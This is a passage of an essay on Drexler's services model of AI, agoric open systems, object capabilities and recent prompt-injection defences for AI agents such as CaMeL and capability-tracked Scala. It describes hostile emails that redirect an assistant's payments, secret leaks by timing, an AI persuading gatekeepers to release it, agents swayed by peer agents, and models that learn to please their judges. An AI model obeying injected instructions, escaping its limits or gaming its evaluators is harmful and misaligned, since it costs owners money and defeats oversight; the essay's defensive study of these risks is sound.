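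His figures for training have dated more. He estimated that training an image or speech system took about 10¹⁹ operations, or three hours on that machine, and that training a translation system took about 10²¹, or twelve days. The largest models of the mid-2020s took more than 10²⁶, which would keep the same machine busy for over 3,000 years. Drexler was right that developers can spread the cost of training over any number of users. But few organisations can afford to train such models, which favours a handful of general models over thousands of the independently trained specialists on which his argument about critics depends.

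### Agents against tools

The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already made the best-known case against relying on tools in the 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". Branwen argued that an AI that only gives advice has to wait for people to act on it, so a company that lets its AI trade or negotiate directly will beat one that doesn't. Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments will learn more.

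Drexler agreed that competition would push people to let machines make fast tactical decisions, such as firing defensive missiles and trading shares. But he argued that strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and that a machine that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could scan the list and pick one by instinct. He pointed out that American planners have spent decades revising their nuclear strategy, although it provides for an immediate response. The argument is persuasive for a few large decisions, but less so for a firm whose machines make 10,000 small decisions a day on prices, staff and suppliers, because those decisions may settle the firm's strategy before the board discusses it.

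Drexler accepted that curious, exploring agents would be trained, and thought developers could then apply the resulting skills to bounded tasks. His services model allows agents as long as they are stable and their tasks have limits.

Drexler discussed these questions with his critics as he wrote. Two AI safety researchers whom he thanked in the report, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, published responses within days of its release. Pablo (2022), in a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Shah's summary as a very clear account of the approach. Ngo, who had talked with Drexler several times over the previous months, thought the ideas important but remained sceptical about many of the conclusions (Thinking Complete (2019), *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*). Tobias Baumann, who wrote his summary from a 2017 draft, found some merit in the ideas but favoured more uncertainty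 about AI than the drafts conveyed (Baumann (2020), *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*).

Drexler accepted that services can also add up to an agent, by accident or on purpose. He saw no clear line between a safe set of services and an unsafe agent, and he expected somebody to build the agent unless others actively prevented it. His example is a learning system with access to the internet and instructions to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall and then spread false news about the company, or crash a power grid. A bounded task serves somebody who wants a bridge well, but somebody who just wants as much money as possible may prefer an agent that never stops, so agents do have a compelling value for that person.

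Drexler's main reply is that very capable services would come before very capable rogue agents, so defenders could use the services to strengthen security before the agents arrived. The defenders would have to use that time well, and ordinary computer security gives little reason to assume they would, since many organisations leave known flaws unfixed for years.

A system can stay within a bounded task and still do terrible harm, for example by designing a deadly virus and then stopping. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought services might be safer and easier to control than agents, but still worried about what malicious people would do with them. Drexler had devoted a chapter to this. He expected AI to strengthen bad actors and to produce services that please people while harming them, as addictive games already do, and he called the second problem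 potentially intractable. In his preface he wrote that the question of what AI systems might choose to do looked relatively manageable, which left the question of what people would choose to do with them.

### A shared library for machines

One large system might still beat many small ones just by knowing more. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposed a way for small systems to keep up. He argued that machines need to be fully literate, able to learn by reading and to write things worth keeping.

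Ordinary language is a clumsy way for machines to share knowledge. The word "bank" may mean a lender or the side of a river, and the reader has to work out which. Neural networks already represent meanings as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Drexler proposed using those lists as the words of a written language for machines, with explicit links between them instead of word order. He called the result quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. Machines would write what they learned into a common store, where others could check, correct and build on it. *QNRs*, the longer report, presents such systems as a possible complement to, or replacement for, today's opaque models.

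Bayesian Investor's *QNR Prospects* (2022) describes the proposal as an extension of three late chapters of the 2019 report, meant to keep the services approach competitive as AI passes human ability. A service could stay small and look up whatever it needed. In the discussion of *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler argued that the classic single agent would not be competitive as a provider of services. A reader noted that he hadn't addressed drift, the gradual change in what words mean to their users, which could make old entries in the store misleading.

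Developers have since adopted part of the idea. Many AI systems search documents by comparing lists of numbers, and they leave notes for one another. The notes are mostly in ordinary language and computer code, however, and most of the systems' knowledge is still stored in the models themselves. This is less efficient than Drexler's proposal, but it has a safety advantage because people can read the notes.

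### After the institute closed

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. Its staff blamed growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy in their closing statement. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Drexler stayed in the city. According to *About the Author* on AI Prospects, he is a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, and advises the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute.

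By then he was writing a series of online essays, *AI Prospects*. In a March essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler (2024) argued that deep learning had produced breakthroughs in protein engineering and so opened a path to molecular machinery. This was the route he had proposed in 1981. Most of the essays are about AI and its effects on states, including essays on achieving safety without trusting AI, persuading rivals to cooperate, and why nobody should bet the future on winning an AI arms race.

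After two years and 27 essays, Drexler condensed the argument in AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He treats intelligence as a resource that people apply, like electric power, rather than a creature that might cooperate or rebel. We expect intelligent things to want to live because animals evolved above all to survive, but developers select AI models for how well they do tasks. Drexler accepts the classic warnings about a system that persistently pursues an unlimited goal, but he denies that a system must do this to be highly capable.

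In the essays, Drexler also proposes a strategy for governments. He argues that no country can be confident of winning an AI race, because it can't know what its rivals have developed in secret or how its own methods will advance. He would rather see rivals adopt inspections that reveal particular threats without exposing other secrets, for example by limiting what inspectors can search for and requiring several parties to approve each search. Advanced manufacturing could then supply defensive weapons quickly enough to make attack pointless. He also argues that enormous gains would make sharing more attractive than fighting. He doesn't expect leaders to accept this now, but he advises analysts to have plans ready for when a crisis makes leaders want them.

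Drexler wrote the condensed version of the series much as he thinks people should run large projects. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, picked out and summarised the core ideas, and Drexler directed the revisions and edited the result. Its account of his own field needs checking, though, because he writes in a footnote that the US National Academy's committee endorsed the physical principles of his manufacturing proposal in 2006, although the committee had declined to rely on his calculations.

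Drexler's readers disagree about how much to trust him. Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by someone who has followed his work on AI for more than a decade, praises his vision of how technology may develop and treats his refusal to see AI in human terms as central to that vision. In the forum discussion of the essay, one commenter asked why anyone should care about Drexler's predictions when his long-term forecasts had been so poor. Another replied that in 1986 Drexler had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, and that he has since almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive.

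### Agents, teams and automated research in 2026

Drexler thinks events have supported his case. In the condensed essay he observes that systems made of many components have become dominant, and that so-called agents mostly organise work on tasks instead of pursuing their own aims. He was more reserved in 2023, when he judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, but admitted that language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected.

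The biggest surprise was how general a single model could be. In 2019 Drexler thought it implausible that training one system as a whole would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. As of December 2026, one model can hold a conversation, translate, write software and prove new theorems. He has adapted by arguing that being a generalist is itself a specialised role, which a model fills alongside others. This preserves his description of AI as services but weakens the safeguards he proposed in 2015, which relied on specialists that lacked the knowledge to do anything else. By 2019 he had argued that a system can know a great deal and still stick to a narrow task, as a good translator does, so his case now rests mostly on limiting the task.

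AI agents now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They fit the services model in several ways. A person assigns the job, the agent stops when it is done, and the underlying model usually stays fixed while it works. But the agent also plans its own steps, chooses its own tools and may run for hours without giving anyone options to choose from. Customers want systems that act, as Branwen expected, though they mostly buy them by the task, as Drexler expected. But Drexler defines a service so broadly that almost anything a company sells would qualify. A fairer test of his model is whether businesses start giving agents standing goals, such as making the company grow, along with money and a lasting memory. The methods used to build current agents don't rule this out.

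Teams of agents look even more like his railway planners. One agent divides a job, others do the pieces and others check the results. But the members are often copies of one model, so they are likely to miss the same errors, and adding more checkers helps much less than it seems to. Agents may also be influenced by agents outside their team. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines in his newsletter *Import AI 443* people sending AI agents as emissaries into online places where AIs talk to each other, and hopes for technology that would keep them from being swayed by "their true peers". Drexler's defences against conspiracy would help inside a closed project, where designers control what each system remembers and whom it deals with, but an agent that keeps its memories and roams the internet has neither restriction.

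Drexler's best prediction was about automated research, which people have been handing to AI task by task. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan for a seed AI looks much less like what happened. But the tasks increasingly go to the same few general models, which help to build their own successors. Drexler assumed that selection for efficiency would remove any behaviour that didn't serve the task, but it will do so only where the people or programs judging the work can tell good results from results that only look good. A model that had learned to please its judges could pass that habit on to its successors through the training data it prepares and the answers it grades.

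Clark also describes a report from researchers who met in July 2025 to discuss what happens if AI research is automated. Among the dangers is "strategic surprise", an advantage that rivals don't see coming. Drexler had acknowledged in 2019 that accelerating progress could concentrate ability in a few hands, and his model applies equally well to one developer or thousands. A company that kept the best research services to itself might gain the kind of lead that Hanson thought unlikely, without building an AI that had gaining such a lead as its goal.

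## From agoric open systems to AI agents with limited permissions

Drexler expected AI services to be safe mainly because each would have a bounded task. People can also limit a program by restricting what it can access, whatever its task, and Drexler had helped to design a system that did this three decades earlier. In 1988 he and Mark S. Miller, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published three papers on running computer systems as markets. Their design included a rule that a program can use only what it creates or another program gives it. Researchers now propose much the same rule for AI agents that read strangers' messages and act for their owners.

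### Programs that pay rent

The main paper, *Markets and Computation*, took the word "agoric" from the agora, the Greek meeting place and market. In an agoric system, programs trade resources as people do in a market. The owners of memory and processor time charge programs for using them. Programs also charge one another for services, may add a royalty for their authors, and pass the total along until it reaches the person who asked for the work. Someone who owns the whole machine pays nothing overall, because the money circulates inside it.

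Miller and Drexler thought prices would prevent waste that fixed rules allow. A common way to share a processor gives every running program an equal turn, so each of ten programs gets a tenth of the time. If one of them starts nine copies of itself, it holds ten of the nineteen turns, and every other program's share falls by almost half. If each copy has to pay for its turns, the program pays for the extra time it takes.

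Prices would also help programs make choices. Suppose a program can store an answer for 2 cents an hour or recalculate it for 5 cents whenever someone asks. If people ask once every two hours, recalculating costs 2.5 cents an hour, so the program should keep the answer. If memory becomes scarce and storage rises to 3 cents an hour, the program should delete the answer. No central manager has to know anything about the calculation.

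The argument came from Hayek, whom Drexler had admired since he was a student. Hayek held that no central planner knows enough to direct an economy, because the knowledge is spread among millions of people and only prices bring it together. Miller and Drexler thought computers were also becoming too complex for one designer's rules. They looked ahead to molecular machines that could build a desktop computer more powerful than a billion mainframes of the day. But they didn't want every program to trade, because bargaining and bookkeeping add overhead. They expected small programs to form something like firms, which would trade with each other.

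Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, proposed auctions for processor time and rent for storage. A program that needs another one pays it a fee so that it can stay in memory, and the machine removes programs that can't pay their rent. This clears out abandoned programs that refer to each other, which are hard to find by other means because each looks as if something still needs it. They have no outside income, so they eventually run out of money.

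In the third paper, *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) considered how evolution might produce software better than anything people could design directly. They compared biological ecosystems, markets and Eurisko, the self-modifying program that Yudkowsky later took as a model for seed AI. They thought cooperation spreads in markets partly because markets suppress force.

The market half of the plan has had little effect on ordinary computers, where the operating system still allocates processor time and memory. One obstacle in 1988 was that Miller and Drexler knew of no secure currency for machines that distrust each other, unless those machines all trusted another machine to act as a bank. Cryptocurrencies later removed that requirement. Agoric, which Miller co-founded, now presents the papers as the foundation for software agents that trade digital assets. The other half of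 the plan, which protects programs from one another, has had more influence.

### The confused deputy

Programs will trade for resources only if they can't take them. Human law punishes theft afterwards, but a computer system can make it impossible. In the 1988 design, program A can gain access to program B in only three ways. It can start with access that its creator had, receive access in a message from a program that already has it, or create B itself.

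Computer scientists now call this the object-capability model. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. Designers had been building capabilities into operating systems since the 1960s, so the idea was not new in 1988. Miller and Drexler wrote that "security rests on inabilities" and added that a well-behaved layer on top of an insecure system cannot provide this protection, because other programs can go around the layer.

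Most computers protect files with access lists instead. Each file has a list of the users who may open it, and the operating system checks whether the user asking is on it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norman Hardy used a nearly true story from about 1977 to explain how this can go wrong. Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, and Foresight has named a prize after him.

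Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file in which the compiler would write debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the notes overwrite the bills.

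Hardy couldn't find a mistake in the code. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in its own directory, because some customers might have a right to use one. It couldn't carry a list of sensitive files either, because somebody would have to update the list for each new one. The engineers tried a command that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some programs needed more than two kinds. By the end, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

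The compiler was the confused deputy because it acted for both Tymshare and the customer, with some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities apart. Under the capability solution, Tymshare gives it a reference to the statistics file, and the customer gives it a reference to the file for the notes. The compiler uses the reference that belongs to each job. A customer who has no reference to the billing file can't hand one over, even if they know the file's name.

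People can pass capabilities on and may find it hard to take them back. The usual solution is to hand over a go-between that forwards requests to the resource until the owner switches it off. This works less well if the borrower has already used the access to obtain something else, because switching off the go-between doesn't recover that.

### Miller's E language

Miller spent much of the next two decades turning the protective half of the design into working software. At a company called Electric Communities, he and his colleagues built the first version of E, a programming language based on object capabilities. They used it for an online world shared between computers whose owners didn't trust each other. The company planned to let users program the things in that world once it could do so safely, but it failed before then. Its board released E to the public, and volunteers continued the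 work.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), set out the principles behind E. His first example was Solitaire, which needs some memory and processor time, a window to draw in, the player's clicks and one file for the score. But on the operating systems of the day, the game ran with all its user's permissions, so a corrupted copy could delete any of the user's files or search their mail for information to sell.

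Miller called his remedy the principle of least authority. It is close to the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Under least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its task needs. Miller preferred "authority" because a program can have effects beyond its own permissions. For example, a program that can't open a file may still be able to get another program to open it.

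He also showed that the way people tell a program what to work on affects how much access it needs. Unix operating systems have two commands that can copy a file. The cp command receives the names of the files as text and has to find them itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. The cat command can receive the two files already open, one for reading and one for writing, and needs access to nothing else.

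Miller's colleague Marc Stiegler used E to build CapDesk, a desktop that applied this idea to ordinary programs. A user who opens a document in a dialog box has already shown which file they want, so CapDesk treats that choice as permission for the program to use that file and no other, and doesn't ask a separate question about permissions.

Two reviewers, David Wagner and E. Dean Tribble, still found many vulnerabilities in a web browser built on the same system. Its designers had specialised in this kind of security for years, so the principle alone doesn't guarantee a safe program.

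The thesis also documents a personal link to Foresight. Miller thanked Drexler for help with the thesis and the earlier papers that went into it, and thanked Chris Hibbert, another guest at the May 2000 gathering.

### An assistant that reads mail and pays bills

Suppose someone gives an AI assistant access to their email and to a bank account containing £6,000, and asks it to deal with the bills. One email, from a stranger, contains instructions for the assistant to send money somewhere else. Security researchers call this prompt injection, the hiding of hostile instructions in material that an AI model reads while doing a task. The model receives its owner's request and the stranger's message as one continuous text. Its training may teach it to ignore the stranger's instructions, but nothing forces it to. If the assistant has broad permissions, a single mistake could lose its owner the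 £6,000.

Least privilege limits the loss a hostile message can cause. The electricity bill is £84, so the owner gives the assistant the right to pay it once, by Friday, for up to £90. The bank's software enforces these limits and never reads the mail. A hostile message could still stop the payment or make the assistant pay the electricity company £6 too much, but it couldn't send money to anyone else.

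The protection depends on where the account number comes from. If the assistant copies it from the message, a false invoice can supply a false account. The owner therefore has to choose the company from a list of saved payees, much as a CapDesk user chooses a file. The assistant's access to mail needs limits too, because an assistant that can read every message and write to anyone could send private messages to a stranger without touching the bank account.

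Hardy's remedy only partly works for an AI model. His compiler followed fixed instructions, so once it had two separate references it would always use the right one. An AI model chooses which of its rights to use based on what it reads, which includes the hostile text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) criticizes agent-building software for relying on the model, the least trustworthy part of the system, to control access. It is safer to prevent whatever reads the stranger's message from deciding what happens next.

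### Keeping the planner away from the mail

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a rule. Once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to follow the rule, all of which make the agent less flexible.

In the simplest design, the agent only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. For example, a customer-service agent might send someone a link to their last order. In another, the agent writes its plan before it reads anything. Asked to send today's schedule to its owner's boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can change what the email says but not who receives it.

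A third arrangement, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. One plans and can use tools such as email, but never receives untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools. It stores any result the planner needs under a label, and the planner can then issue an instruction such as "send this to John" without receiving the contents.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a complete system of this kind, called CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The planning model turns the owner's request into a short computer program. An interpreter, ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program step by step, calling the reading model when needed and recording where every value came from. Before each action, it checks those records against rules the owner or developer has set.

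To pay the electricity bill, the program might find the company's newest message, have the reader extract the amount, and send that amount to the saved payee. The rules might refuse any payee whose details came from a message, and any amount above £90. A hostile message could still cause the reader to report £89 instead of £84, but it couldn't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before anything opened the mail.

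Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in email, banking, workplace chat and travel, together with attempts to hijack the agent. CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of agent without protection.

### The cost in other settings

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance than earlier tests when it tried CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent hands parts of a job to others. Across five AI models and 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planner has to write its program before it sees any results, so it has to anticipate their form, and stronger models are probably better at this.

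On a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for teams, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average, and CaMeL reduced this to 0.2 percent. The unprotected rate varied widely by model, at 36 percent for GPT-4.1 and zero for the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warned against concluding that GPT-5.5 was immune, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in larger tests.

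Small success rates can also mislead, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 12.9 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in five attempts. At 0.2 percent, reaching even odds would take roughly 350 attempts. A defence that blocks a type of attack completely is therefore much more valuable than one that only makes it succeed rarely.

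The remaining 0.2 percent came from a single gap. Each agent in the team kept untrusted text away from its own planner, but when one agent passed a summary of that text to another, the second agent's planner received it as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by giving the agents one channel for instructions and another for data that the receiving planner can't read. No attack in their test then succeeded, but the change lowered the score on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points. The two channels work like cat, which receives an open file, while an agent that receives everything as text is closer to cp.

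The method works less well for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out in advance what to do in every situation it could predict. The planner's programs averaged 213 lines, against 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran. The agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading unprotected models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could still use misleading images to steer the agent towards a bad choice among those already there.

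### Checking the agent's code before it runs

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues used object capabilities more directly in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). Their agent acts by writing programs in a restricted version of the programming language Scala. To use a folder, website or command, a program must hold a capability for it. Before the program runs, the compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use, and rejects the program if any piece could use one it shouldn't.

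For extra protection, secret documents reach the agent in a sealed wrapper, and the agent can run code on the contents only if that code has no capabilities. It can therefore summarise a contract but can't send it anywhere, because the summarising code has no network access. The summary also stays in a wrapper. The owner can read it on their own screen, but the agent sees a row of asterisks.

Odersky and colleagues made 131 attempts to get secrets out of each of two models. In some they hid instructions in files, and in others they asked directly or posed as an administrator. Neither model leaked anything with the wrappers on. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets twice and MiniMax M2.5 eleven times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed 99 percent of its legitimate tasks with the wrappers and 83 percent without them, though the researchers suspected that their limits on time and steps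 had held it back when the wrappers were off.

The restricted language had little effect on performance in ordinary tasks. Three models did slightly better on customer-service tasks with it than with normal tool use, and one model fixed 41.7 percent of a set of software bugs, compared with 43.3 percent without it. These results look better than CaMeL's, but the comparison isn't fair because the tests were different.

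The guarantee covers only the restricted language. If the agent is allowed to start other programs, those programs can do whatever the computer allows. An agent could also leak a secret slowly through timing, by working longer when part of the secret has a certain value. And the compiler can't check whether a permitted action is wise.

### What permissions can't fix

Odersky and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that the AI model might be working for an attacker. Such a system protects people whether the model is hijacked, mistaken or pursuing bad goals of its own. This makes the method useful in AI safety as well as ordinary computer security, because people can limit what a model can do without first discovering its goals.

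Limiting an AI's permissions doesn't improve its goals, however. An assistant allowed to pay bills can still choose the worse of two electricity contracts every year for as long as its owner trusts it. A coding agent allowed to edit only one project can still write a flaw that does damage when somebody else runs the code with wider permissions. This is Miller's distinction between permission and authority. It applies to anything an AI produces that people then act on, so even an AI adviser with no permissions has authority through the people who follow its advice.

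A sufficiently capable AI might also look for mistakes in the software that limits its permissions. Wagner and Tribble found many such mistakes in software whose developers had tried hard to avoid them. The AI could also try to persuade its owner to grant it more permissions. Yudkowsky, playing the part of an AI, persuaded three of his five gatekeepers to let him out.

Owners often grant too much permission without being persuaded to, because narrow permissions are inconvenient. An assistant that can pay only the electricity bill has to ask for permission again when the water bill arrives. Odersky and colleagues observed that coding agents often get access to a whole project folder, which may contain passwords. Asking the owner to approve each risky step works badly, because people who see dozens of harmless requests a day stop reading them.

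Competition pushes the same way. If protection reduces task completion as much as CaMeL did in the industrial tests, a company that removed it could sell an assistant that completes about 20 more tasks in every hundred. Customers notice each failed task immediately, whereas attacks are rare and may harm somebody else, such as the people whose letters are in the mailbox. But the loss in completed tasks seems to shrink as models improve, and designs like CapDesk's, in which people grant access by doing what they would have done anyway, would reduce the nuisance further.

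### Which papers cite Miller

Two papers from 2026 draw on Miller's work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* says its treatment of authority "descends from object-capability theory" and credits him with unifying that theory. It adopts the rule that the holder of a right can pass on a weaker version but never a stronger one. Suppose a manager may pay any supplier up to £10,000, the manager's assistant may pay only utilities, and the assistant's helper may spend only £100. The helper can pay utilities up to £100, however the request reaches it. *Delegation Without Trust* cites Hardy and a paper Miller co-wrote about common misunderstandings of capabilities.

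Odersky and colleagues also adopt the object-capability model by name and discuss E as another language that could support their method. They clearly know Miller's work, but they built the method on Scala because it already tracks capabilities the way they needed.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) and *AgentCap* (2026) both cite Hardy, and the former also cites older security research by Saltzer and Schroeder. *DelegateGuard* (2026) cites the confused deputy and earlier capability systems. It ties each right to a holder and a purpose, so that a helper can't reuse an expired right or create a broader one for its own helpers. Hardy encountered the confused deputy problem at Tymshare about a decade before the 1988 papers, so citing him isn't evidence of Foresight's influence.

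CaMeL seems to have come by a different route. It builds directly on Willison's arrangement of two models, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) attributes CaMeL's approach to classical software security. CaMeL uses the word "capabilities" for labels that record where each piece of data came from and who may see it. These labels are closer to the information-flow labels that Dorothy Denning described in the 1970s than to Miller's references. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CaMeL, recommend least privilege as a standard security principle and cite neither Miller nor Hardy. Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote both papers, has received a grant from Foresight, but the grant doesn't show where the ideas came from.

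One person, Wagner, moved from Miller's circle to research on prompt injection. He reviewed the browser built on E and later helped design Joe-E, a version of Java influenced by E. He co-wrote a 2024 paper on StruQ, a defence that trains a model to tell instructions from data but doesn't limit what the model can do if the training fails.

AI researchers would almost certainly have adopted least privilege without Miller or Foresight, since it was in the textbooks long before anyone built an AI agent. Miller's influence is easiest to document where agents hand work to other agents and someone has to decide how much authority to pass on with it. Even there, a design that closely resembles his work may not derive from it. Peters-Gill and colleagues added two channels to CaMeL that do for agents what cat does for files, but they credit the underlying idea to CaMeL itself and to control-flow integrity,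 an established technique that stops attackers from diverting a program from its intended path.

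## Gaming the Future and the Intelligent Cooperation program

The 1988 papers on agoric systems were about programs inside computers. Three decades later, Mark Miller applied their ideas to a world in which some programs might be smarter than people. With Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, who later became Foresight's chief executive, he argued that people should prepare for many AIs, none strong enough to rule the rest, and make it safe to trade with them, rather than try to build one perfectly good superintelligence. In such a multipolar world, several powers, human or AI, hold each other in check. Bostrom calls the opposite, a world with one decision-maker at the top, a singleton.

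### From meetings about AI to a book

By 2018 Foresight was holding whole meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The guests listed in its *AGI Timeframes Policy White Paper* came from Google Brain, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, among others. *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020) reports on the 2018 meeting, which dealt with rivalry between great powers. Miller, Peterson and Robin Hanson put their names to the next report, *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019).

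Duettmann then edited a book with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had worked on the 2018 report. Foresight calls it *Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*, though the title page has *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy and Duettmann, 2020). It reprints ten journal papers from 2019. In the preface, the editors wrote that they hoped coordination would let AI developers slow down when necessary instead of racing and cutting corners on safety. One paper proposed using the technology behind cryptocurrencies to keep AI safe, and another discussed what would keep the peace in a society of AIs. Miller, Peterson and Drexler wrote none of the ten, so the volume's main link to the later book is Duettmann.

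Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had already set out most of the central argument of *Gaming the Future* in a 2017 paper for a colloquium on catastrophic risk, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. So the Intelligent Cooperation meetings probably gave them an audience and critics more than the argument itself.

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann tested the chapters on a monthly seminar, the Intelligent Cooperation group. In *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, they invited people working on decentralised technology to hear talks based on the book they were still writing. The speakers included Hanson, the economist Vernon Smith and Gernot Heiser, a specialist in secure operating systems. Others had much older ties to the circle. Chris Hibbert and Marc Stiegler gave seminars, and James Bennett, from Foresight's first board, and David Friedman commented on the draft.

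Foresight's own press published the result, *Gaming the future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022), which was also put online as a "living book" with a weekly book club. The book's sales page, Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, carries praise from the AI researcher Peter Norvig and the novelist David Brin, but both had given seminars to the group, so they were not really outside reviewers. Technical meetings on cryptography, security and AI followed in 2022 and 2023. Foresight Institute's *2024 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* presents these, the earlier AGI meetings and a new grants program as one continuous effort.

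### The argument of the book

*Gaming the Future* starts from the fact that people want different things. Philosophers have never settled who is right, and future minds may want things stranger still. Foresight Institute's *Overview*, an early chapter, therefore recommends letting people deal with each other voluntarily, which doesn't require anyone to settle the disagreement. Suppose a woman would part with her piano for £300 and a buyer would pay £600. At £400 she gains £100 and he gains £200, and nobody has to decide what a piano is really worth. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The sale may fail that test if the buyer's playing disturbs a neighbour, so the rule needs laws and customs about harm to third parties.

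Repeated billions of times, such dealings make civilisation a superintelligence. In 1988 Miller and Drexler imagined a sealed box with a window, through which problems are passed in and rewards are offered for solutions. A box of algae and fish can turn light into food but not much else. A box containing a person can solve many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilisation can solve vastly more. By that test civilisation is already far more intelligent than anyone in it, and it already combines people with machines. Peterson and colleagues add that civilisation has no goal of its own. They attribute its safety to its tendency to grow in directions its members agree to.

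To keep cooperation voluntary, people need to be able to make binding agreements and defend themselves from theft. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could help with the agreements. A program can hold a client's £500 and release it when the designer's file passes an agreed test. But it can't verify that a builder has mended a roof, because it relies on a report from a person or sensor, and the report may be false. Programmers call this the oracle problem, and Miller and his colleagues admit they haven't solved it.

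*Gaming the Future* proposes secure software as the defense against theft, including the object capabilities that Miller had spent his career on. Its best example is seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof that it enforces its own rules. The proof holds however clever the attacker is, provided that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, which makes seL4 attractive for containing AI. Adoption is the hard part, because the world has spent trillions of dollars on software built on weaker foundations. The hope is that secure systems will grow alongside the old ones and eventually displace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes. This could start in cryptocurrency, where thieves attack constantly and insecure programs soon lose their money.

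AIs then join this arrangement as additional players. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI, compares the task with writing the US Constitution. James Madison gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another instead of trying to find angels to govern, and he accepted that this would make government slower. The chapter also quotes Drexler's remark from *Engines of Creation* that "AI systems can control AI systems", which shows that it drew on the founder of nanotechnology.

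Someone giving an AI a job can choose which AI to use, inspect how it works, limit its permissions, explain the request clearly, reward good work and check the results. These methods all miss some problems, but not the same ones. Limiting an assistant's permissions won't stop it from choosing a bad supplier, for example, but checking the invoices later may reveal the mistake.

In 2017 Peterson, Miller and Duettmann agreed with Bostrom that a sudden AI takeoff was more likely than a gradual one, though Hanson doubted this. They argued that people who know enough to give the first superintelligence a good goal also know enough to stop it from taking over and to distribute the technology to many parties instead. Limiting what a machine can reach may well be easier than giving it perfect values. But whoever is ahead would have to choose to limit the AI and share the technology when their advantage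 is greatest and they have the least reason to share.

### Drexler's sums

The hope that rivals will prefer trade to conquest rests partly on an idea that Miller and Drexler call Paretotopia, a future that nearly everyone would prefer to the present. Miller first worked out the idea with Drexler, according to Duettmann (2024) in the revised *Gaming the Future*. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists in London, Drexler explained why great wealth could make such a future possible. He returned to the argument in a 2024 essay with the same title.

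Suppose two sides each own half of all wealth, and the value of wealth grows with its natural logarithm, so every doubling adds 0.69. If the total is fixed, one side can double its wealth only by taking everything the other has. If AI multiplies the total by a thousand and the two sides still split it evenly, each gains 6.9, about the same as ten doublings. The table gives each side's change in value compared with today.

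| Total resources | Both, if they split evenly | A side that takes 90 percent | The side left with 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| Up by half | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
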